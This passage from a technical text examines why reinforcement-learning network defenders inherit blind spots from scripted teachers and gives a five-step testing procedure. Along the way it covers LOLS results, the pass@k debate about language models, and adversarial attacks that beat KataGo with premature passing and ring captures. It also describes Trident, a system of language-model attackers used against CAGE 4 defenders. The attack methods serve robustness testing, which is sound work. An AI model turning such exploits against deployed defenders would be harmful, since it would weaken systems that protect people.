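A poor teacher can still help a learner. In the combat simulation described earlier, a weak script helped a learner go on to much harder levels. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied what makes such improvement possible.

LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) lets the learner act until some decision point, then tries every available action there. After each one, either the teacher or the learner finishes the episode, and LOLS scores the action by the final result. The learner trains on these scores instead of the teacher's choices, so it can prefer an action that the teacher never takes.

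In one experiment, Chang and colleagues trained programs to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The table shows the percentage of words each program correctly linked to the words they depend on. The "arbitrary" teacher picks any legal action, and the "greedy" teacher picks a good action when the choice is obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise.

| Acts before the decision | Finishes the episode | Arbitrary teacher | Greedy teacher | Optimal teacher |
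|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 68.7 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Learner | Teacher | 75.8 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| Learner | Teacher or learner, equally often (LOLS) | 89.4 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Learner | Learner | 87.5 | 86.8 | 86.9 |

With LOLS, a learner did almost as well with an arbitrary teacher as with an optimal one. The learner in the bottom row doesn't use the teacher, so the 0.7-point spread there roughly indicates the noise.

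When the teacher acted before the decision, the learner practised only in states the teacher reached, so its errors could compound just as a clone's can. Chang and colleagues prove that such a learner can appear to master its training examples and still do much worse than the teacher.

They also used network intrusion data, with 4.9 million training records in five classes. LOLS had an average cost of 0.266 with a teacher that chose classes arbitrarily, the same as with an optimal teacher. The cost was 1.670 when the arbitrary teacher both acted before the decision and finished the episode. But a learner that didn't use the teacher also reached 0.266, so this task didn't need one.

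These tasks are much easier to explore than a computer network. Classifying a record takes at most three choices between two options, and the parser has three kinds of action, so trying every option at every decision is practical. In a 100-turn CAGE 2 game, this would require simulating 14,500 continuations and would still test only one changed action at a time. The three-action repair helps only when all three actions are in place, so a learner that accepts a single change only if it improves the outcome would never find it.

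Even when changing one decision at a time can improve a policy, the process may be very slow. Chang and colleagues construct a problem with T decisions in which any method that works this way needs on the order of 2^T updates to reach a policy that no single change can improve. With 30 decisions, that is about a billion updates, even if the method knows exactly how well each policy it considers performs.

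### The dispute over language models

Researchers who train language models disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its starting policy or only makes it better at what it could already do. Their experiments are from outside security, but one of their measures, *pass@k*, is useful here. The model attempts each mathematics or programming problem many times, and pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.995²⁵⁶, or about 72%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, and pass@256 gives a rough idea of how many problems the model can solve at all.

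In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with a reward for correct answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate with one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the success rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Six training algorithms, including PPO, gave similar results.

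A model may guess the right answer after enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved on a school-mathematics benchmark. The original model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The overall pattern was the same for programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

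*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern appears mainly in subjects where the original model is already well trained, and that longer reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities in other subjects. Its training method includes measures to keep the model exploring. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested ProRL's models question by question. Four of ProRL's eight authors, including Liu, also worked on the later study.

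The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the original at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, it was ahead with one attempt (28% versus 4%) but behind with 1,024 (30% versus 40%). Training can add abilities, but in every model that Wu and colleagues tested, the losses outnumbered the gains. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in thousands of attempts might not solve it if tested again.

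By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and dataset. Supervised training caused no net loss on any of six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning caused a net loss on four.

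Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two approaches. They begin with a flaw in a common training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here r_i is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems it always fails, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

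In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models with seven or eight billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. This supports the claim that a model can go beyond its starting policy, but here the teacher provided examples of what the model lacked.

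A cloned network defender is in a similar position to the original language model, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that already occurs now and then. The defender is worse off in that a clone of a short script may have only one response to each situation, while a language model learns from a vast range of text and can produce many different solutions. But CAGE penalises damage on every turn, so two failed games usually have different scores, which show which game was worse. The defender also interacts repeatedly with its environment, and Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may be part of what limits language models. The language-model results therefore make inherited blind spots in security more plausible, but don't show how common those blind spots are.

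### No direct test in security

None of the security studies discussed so far removed a rule from a hand-built teacher, trained learners on both versions and compared them. Foley and Highnam swapped the attacker used as the training opponent. Wang and colleagues replaced the entire starting pool in their patrol game, and Chang and colleagues replaced the whole teacher. McFadden and colleagues trained an agent that writes database attacks both with and without practice at getting past input filters, which changed the training situations rather than a teacher's rules. It is therefore unknown how much of a security learner's weakness comes from gaps in its teacher.

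The experiment would be simple to run on CAGE 2. Engineers could remove the decoy rule from the six-rule defender, clone both versions, and give both clones the same amount of PPO training over the same random seeds. If only the clone of the full defender ended up using decoys well, the other clone's weakness would have come from the missing rule. A third learner, trained without a teacher, would show whether PPO learns to use decoys by itself.

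Removing the decoy rule would probably also make the script a weaker defender, so a difference between the clones might only reflect how well their teachers defend. To separate the two effects, the engineers could keep the rule in another copy of the script and add random mistakes until that copy scored as badly as the version without decoys. A learner cloned from that copy would have an equally weak teacher that still used decoys.

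A missing decoy is also an easy gap to fill, because one action can bring a benefit within a few turns. The arithmetic above suggests that PPO would often find it. A rule that requires several actions in order would be a harder test, especially if the reward improved only after the last one.

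## Testing the trained agent for inherited blind spots and repairing them

A team with a finished agent doesn't yet know which of the script's rules to suspect. The five steps below narrow the search. Removing a suspected rule from the script and retraining would show what that rule contributes.

### Step 1: train a control without the teacher

The control is a second learner with the same network, reward and opponents, but no teacher. If only the taught learner mishandles a situation, the teacher may be the cause, but if both do, it probably isn't. Both learners need the same total number of training turns, so if the taught learner cloned 200,000 recorded turns and then practised for 2.3 million, the control should practise for 2.5 million.

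Luck in training can hide the effect of a teacher or look like one. The three scores that Rice and colleagues got by retraining KEEP, the learned CAGE 4 defender, have a standard deviation of about 66 points. With n runs of each learner, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

66 × √(2/n)

This comes to 42 points for five runs each and 21 points for twenty. With five runs each, a gap of less than about 84 points could easily be luck. Three scores give only a rough idea of the spread, but one run of each learner is clearly not enough.

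McFadden and colleagues checked 66 security studies for 11 recurring faults and found an average of 5.8 per study, with at least two in every one. In 57.6% of the studies they found no discussion of repeated training runs. They also found that 42.4% didn't show that training had settled before it stopped, and 28.8% showed this only in part. This matters here because a learner that stops early will still resemble its teacher, and more training might remove the blind spot. In McFadden and colleagues' own trials on a version of CAGE 2, two of four PPO settings were still improving after 2.5 million turns. Only seven of the 66 studies concern network defence, and the review left out teams of learning agents, so its percentages describe security research in general, not the CAGE 4 defenders.

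### Why the control matters: KataGo

KataGo plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, and it is far stronger than any human. It learned by playing against itself rather than by copying a scripted teacher, though its programmers designed some of its inputs by hand. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

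Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, with only 0.13% as much training as KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

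The rule stopped the first attack, so the researchers trained another attacker against the patched program. It lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Training this attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting particular weaknesses rather than by playing well.

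If KataGo had started from a script, its weakness against ring-shaped groups of stones would have looked like an inherited blind spot. A control agent trained by self-play alone would have had the same weakness, which would have shown that the script was not the cause. Wang and colleagues also found that the attack, without further training, worked on other strong Go programs. Two agents can therefore share a weakness because they trained in similar ways, even if neither learned from the other.

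### Step 2: find where the learner and the teacher fail together

Agreement with the teacher isn't a fault in itself, since a good learner should agree with a good rule. The suspicious states are those where the two agree and the action is bad. To find them, engineers can collect states from games played by the learner, the script and the control, and record what each would do there. As with DAgger, a script with a memory has to follow each game from its first turn. The cost of the learner's choice in state s is

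regret(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_L)

where a_L is the learner's action, and Q(s, a) is the average return when the simulator takes action a once and the learner plays the rest of the game.

Suppose the learner and the script agree in 8,000 of 10,000 states, and the learner's regret exceeds 5 points in 300 of those 8,000. If the control also chooses badly in 60 of the 300, the other 240 are the best candidates for inherited blind spots. High regret in states where the learner disagrees with the script is more likely to come from the learner's own mistakes.

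In CAGE 2, testing 145 actions in a single state, with 20 continuations of 50 turns for each action, takes 145,000 simulated turns. Testing twenty states would take 2.9 million, slightly more than a typical training run. Engineers should therefore begin with states that came shortly before large losses. They should also retest the leading actions with new random numbers, because the best of 145 noisy averages will usually look better than it is. Like LOLS, this test changes one action at a time, so it can miss a repair that requires changing several.

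Some states look like blind spots only because the defender lacked information. Wolk and colleagues trained a CAGE 2 defender that received no false alarms, missed no intrusions and knew which attacker it faced. Its total score was −54.7, compared with −57.1 for their best ordinary defender. If an informed defender like this one also does badly in a state, better rules are unlikely to help. This test is imperfect, though, because two of their ordinary defenders beat the informed one against the B_line attacker.

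### Step 3: start episodes in states the teacher never reached

The grid of machines and access levels that engineers drew up before training has empty cells, such as root access on the operational server. Engineers can now start games in those states. If the simulator lets them set the state directly, they also have to make the defender's remembered alerts match it. It is safer to let a random defender play the first 20 or 30 turns and then hand over to the trained agent, which also guarantees that the state can occur in a real game.

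The script, the learner and the control should all play from the same starting points. If the script recovers well but the learner doesn't, the script had a good rule that never came up in the recorded games, and DAgger can teach it to the learner. If the script and the learner both fail while the control succeeds, the script's rules are probably at fault. If all three fail, the position may already be lost.

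A change in timing can also take a defender into unfamiliar states. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders without a teacher in MiniCAGE, a reimplementation of CAGE 2 where a perfect score is zero, and then changed which side moves first.

| Order of play in training | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 |
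| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 |

A defender that had always moved first lost about four times as many points when it had to move second. Rules can implicitly depend on the order of play, so the procedure for testing any script should include changing that order.

### Step 4: test on unseen attackers and networks

Hicks and colleagues, who collected advice from 25 practitioners, recommend writing down what is uncertain about the real network before building a simulator. Their list includes the network's layout, the behaviour of staff and attackers, and mistakes in detection. Engineers can also use this list as a test plan, varying one item at a time.

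In an early test of this kind in 2022, Wolk and colleagues made three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. The first swapped the names and operating systems of four user machines and changed the attacker's route between machines. The second swapped two enterprise servers, and the third gave the attacker extra routes from user machines to servers. The table gives total scores for four of their defenders.

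| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 37 PPO policies | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| PPO trained on a sequence of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One tuned PPO policy | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Two-level PPO (action, then target) | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

(The first defender's published total for the swapped user machines is −166.2, but its six parts add up to only −140.9.)

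The swaps harmed the defenders more than the extra routes did. Each input to these defenders refers to a particular machine, so the swaps made some of what they had learned about individual machines false. Swapping the servers' operating systems probably made the decoys they had learned to use useless. Wolk and colleagues consider the extra routes the most realistic of the three changes, because a defender usually knows what its machines are but may not know every path between them.

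The inefficient new attacker in their other test, mentioned in the first section, was a version of Meander that could attack the same machine again. A defender that did nothing improved from −972 to −794 over 100 turns, and the Restore-only rule improved from −192.6 to −175.2. Five of the six learned defenders got worse, by between 2.6 and 14.7 points, while the two-level defender improved. A script that holds steady while its learner gets worse, as happened here, suggests that the learner's weakness came from its training and not from the rules. (None of these learners had copied that script, however.)

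More recently, McFadden and colleagues tested MiniCAGE defenders against two scripted attackers, B_line and Meander. A defender trained only against B_line scored −19.0 against B_line and −104.1 against Meander, while one trained only against Meander scored −79.0 and −61.0. Training against both gave −40.2 and −79.2. The researchers conclude that mixed training reduces the damage from an unfamiliar attacker. But the defender trained against both had a worst score no better than the Meander-trained defender's, and when the attacker varied between games, it beat the B_line-trained defender by only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. These results also give little evidence of how a defender trained against two scripts would perform against a third. In the wider review, 34.9% of the studies did not adequately account for changes in the environment and 19.7% did so only partly. The studies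 most often omitted changes in the other side's behaviour.

### Step 5: train an attacker against the frozen agent

The most demanding test is to train an attacker against a fixed defender. Wang and colleagues did this with the Go program KataGo. Their attackers played the frozen program repeatedly and trained only on their own moves, so they learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. A new attacker loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, which gives it little to learn from, so the researchers started with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose. Engineers who saved copies of a network defender during training can do the same.

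The result is only a lower bound on the defender's weakness, because a better attacker may exist. Training several attackers from different starting points helps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) usually continued training from a finished attacker and got variations on the ring attack. When they started from an early, less specialised version of an attacker, one attacker found an unrelated attack.

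To test for inherited blind spots, engineers can train one attacker against the script, one against the learner and one against the control, then run each attacker against all three defenders. If the attacker trained against the script also beats the learner but not the control, the learner probably shares a weakness with the script. All three attackers need the same training budget, or the best-trained one will appear to reveal the most weaknesses.

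#### Trident

In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind on CAGE 4. They first recorded 13,744 episodes of hand-written attackers playing against fixed learned defenders in CAGE 4 and a second simulator, CyberWheel. Their attacking system contains three language models. One summarises a recorded episode, one proposes a strategy, and one turns the strategy into a program that plays against the defender. Reinforcement learning trains only the model that proposes strategies, using a score calculated from the game's log. They trained a separate attacker for each defender, as well as ordinary PPO attackers for comparison.

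H-MARL3 in the table is H-MARL Expert, and MARL is a team of independent PPO defenders. The last two columns compare Trident with the standard scripted attacker.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Extra points lost | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202.3 | −311.1 | −2,083.7 | 1,881 | 930% |
| H-MARL3 | −132.6 | −271.9 | −849.9 | 717 | 541% |
| H-MARL4 | −940.9 | −314.5 | −2,241.7 | 1,301 | 138% |
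| MARL | −171.1 | −262.1 | −1,716.7 | 1,546 | 903% |

Masukawa and colleagues emphasise the average of the four percentages, 628%, which depends heavily on each defender's starting score. H-MARL4 lost almost twice as many extra points as H-MARL3, but its percentage is about a quarter as large because it started from a much worse score. The four defenders' combined losses rose by 376%. In CyberWheel, where defenders earn positive scores, Trident reduced the defender from 4,575 points to 36. This counts as a 99% loss, far below the 628% average, even though the defender lost nearly everything it had earned. Points lost, or the loss as a share of what a do-nothing defender loses against the same attacker, would be easier to compare.

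A weak search for attacks can make a defender look stronger than it is. Against H-MARL4, the PPO attacker did only a third as much damage as the script, so a team that tested with PPO alone would have concluded that the defender coped well with a trained attacker. In CyberWheel, by contrast, the PPO attacker did more damage than Trident, reducing the defender's score to −66. Engineers should therefore keep the scripted attackers in the test alongside PPO and report the defender's worst score against any attacker.

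A large drop does not always require a learned attacker. Rice and colleagues' hand-written Wrecker lowered H-MARL Expert's score to −843, almost as low as Trident did.

These defenders had trained against scripted attackers, and their losses suggest they had overfitted to those attackers. The losses are not evidence of inherited blind spots, because KEEP and MARL had no hand-built teacher. The evidence for overfitting is also incomplete, because a stronger attacker will hurt any defender, and the main comparison includes neither a hand-built defender nor one trained against attackers that adapt. The case for overfitting would be much stronger if such a defender had lost far fewer points to Trident.

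### Repairing the teacher

When the tests identify one bad rule, the obvious repair is for engineers to correct it in the script, record new episodes, train a new agent to imitate them, and repeat the reinforcement learning, ideally over several random seeds. This takes as much work as the original project. Engineers can save work by continuing to train the existing agent, using the corrected script as a guide in the affected states, but an agent that gives its old response a probability close to 1 may change slowly.

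KataGo's no-passing rule is the closest published example of such a correction, although it was added to the finished program rather than used as a teacher. The rule weakened the program only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The rule worked as intended, but the next attacker found a different weakness. Engineers should therefore repeat all five steps after a repair, not just the test the agent failed.

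*Several dissimilar teachers* can fill gaps that one script leaves. If two scripts each lack 30% of the responses a good defender needs, and their gaps are independent, only 9% are missing from both. If the same people wrote both scripts from the same playbook, the share missing from both may stay close to 30%. Wolk and colleagues' vote among 37 policies illustrates the danger of shared gaps, although those policies were defenders, not teachers. They took the same kind of input and had trained against the same two attackers. The vote scored best on the original network but did worse than a single tuned policy on two of the three altered networks.

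Dissimilar teachers will also choose conflicting actions. If one restores a server and another places a decoy there, a clone of both may choose between the two at random and carry out neither plan properly. Letting one teacher control each whole episode, and giving the learner an input that identifies that teacher, avoids some of this confusion. That input must still be set when the agent is deployed, and none of the security studies here tests how well this works.

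*Randomising the script's rules* is an easier way to vary the demonstrations. A script that restores a machine after two alerts could instead draw a threshold of one, two or three at the start of each game. It could also replace 5% of its actions with one picked at random from the other 144 in CAGE 2, so that each of those would appear about once in 2,880 turns. When training a clone, the label for such a turn should be the action the script would normally have chosen. The clone then sees how to recover from a random mistake without learning to make it. A method that learns from rewards, such as DQfD, needs the action actually taken. In both cases the recorded games will be worse than the script's usual ones, and random actions will rarely produce a useful sequence of moves.

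The evidence for randomisation comes from changes to the simulator, not to a teacher. In the MiniCAGE experiment on timing, training with a random order of play lowered the score by 2.7 points in the usual order and raised it by 44 points in the reverse order. *AI vs. AI*, a poster by Miles on British defence research, describes defenders trained on networks written by the language model GPT-4. They did better on unfamiliar networks as the number of training networks grew.

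### Changing what the learner practises

*Resets to rare states* give the learner practice in states where its teacher had none. Suppose the learner spends one turn in 10,000 in a certain state. Starting 1% of its 100-turn games there adds about one more turn in 10,000, which only doubles its practice. Stopping those games after ten turns allows ten times as many starts in the same computing time. But the critic then has to estimate the value of the turns that were cut off, and its estimates may be poor in states where it has had little training. Resets also don't make the learner try new actions in those states.

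McFadden and colleagues' experiment with database attacks suggests that practising on harder targets helps. An agent that had practised on websites with input filters found 41.1% of the weaknesses on filtered test sites, compared with 29.8% for an agent that had practised only without filters, though the margins of error overlap slightly. On unfiltered sites the two agents did about equally well, at 88.5% and 88.7%.

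KataGo's developer used resets on a larger scale. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The new version never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new version, using 8% of the computing spent on the defence, and the attacker's win rate rose from zero back to 92%. The developer then added positions from two of the team's newer attackers. Another variation won 56% of games against the next version, even at 65,536 visits. The program had learned to handle only the rings it had practised on, whereas human beginners easily learn to handle rings in general.

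An *exploration bonus* doesn't require anyone to know which states are missing, but there is little evidence that it helps in network defence. Foley and colleagues' curiosity bonus helped only one of their two defenders. Most of Wolk and colleagues' defenders used a curiosity bonus, while their single tuned PPO policy explored with random noise. That policy's performance fell the least when the user machines changed but fell heavily when the servers changed. The defenders differed in many other ways, so these results don't show which method is better. In a network full of staff, a curiosity bonus may also reward the learner for watching their random activity, because it is hard to predict. Engineers can fade the bonus out later in training, as they do with a teacher's advice.

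*Trained opponents in the loop* address assumptions about the attacker. Engineers train an attacker against the defender, train the defender against that attacker, and repeat. In a version from BAE Systems, a defence company, defenders from successive rounds form a weighted group. Miles reports that exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 on CAGE 2 and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 on another simulator, PrimAITE. Exploitability here is the attacker's gain from switching to the best new strategy that training can find.

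The value of −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the old one. An attacker can always keep its current strategy, so its true gain from switching can't be less than zero, and the negative figure understates it. The defender may well have become harder to beat, but the search for an attacker also fell short. Double oracle's guarantee doesn't apply here, because exact best responses are intractable in a large network game, as Lanier and Vorobeychik point out.

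Tseng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of repeated training, with nine rounds on KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its results levelled off. The attacker then trained against the improved program. With enough search, each new version usually beat every earlier attacker, and quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest one. But the ninth attacker won 42% of games against the final version even at 65,536 visits, after 26% as much training. A new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training. It used another form of the ring attack. The final version did take more computation to attack when it searched more.

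Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too, so the type of network wasn't the cause. They suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves the same way gives a program little incentive to explore. For an agent that defends a computer network, each round of attack and repair requires another full training run for both sides, and the defender's record against earlier attackers is weak evidence of how it will do against a new one. Engineers therefore need to reserve part of the budget for testing with a new attacker that wasn't used in the repair.
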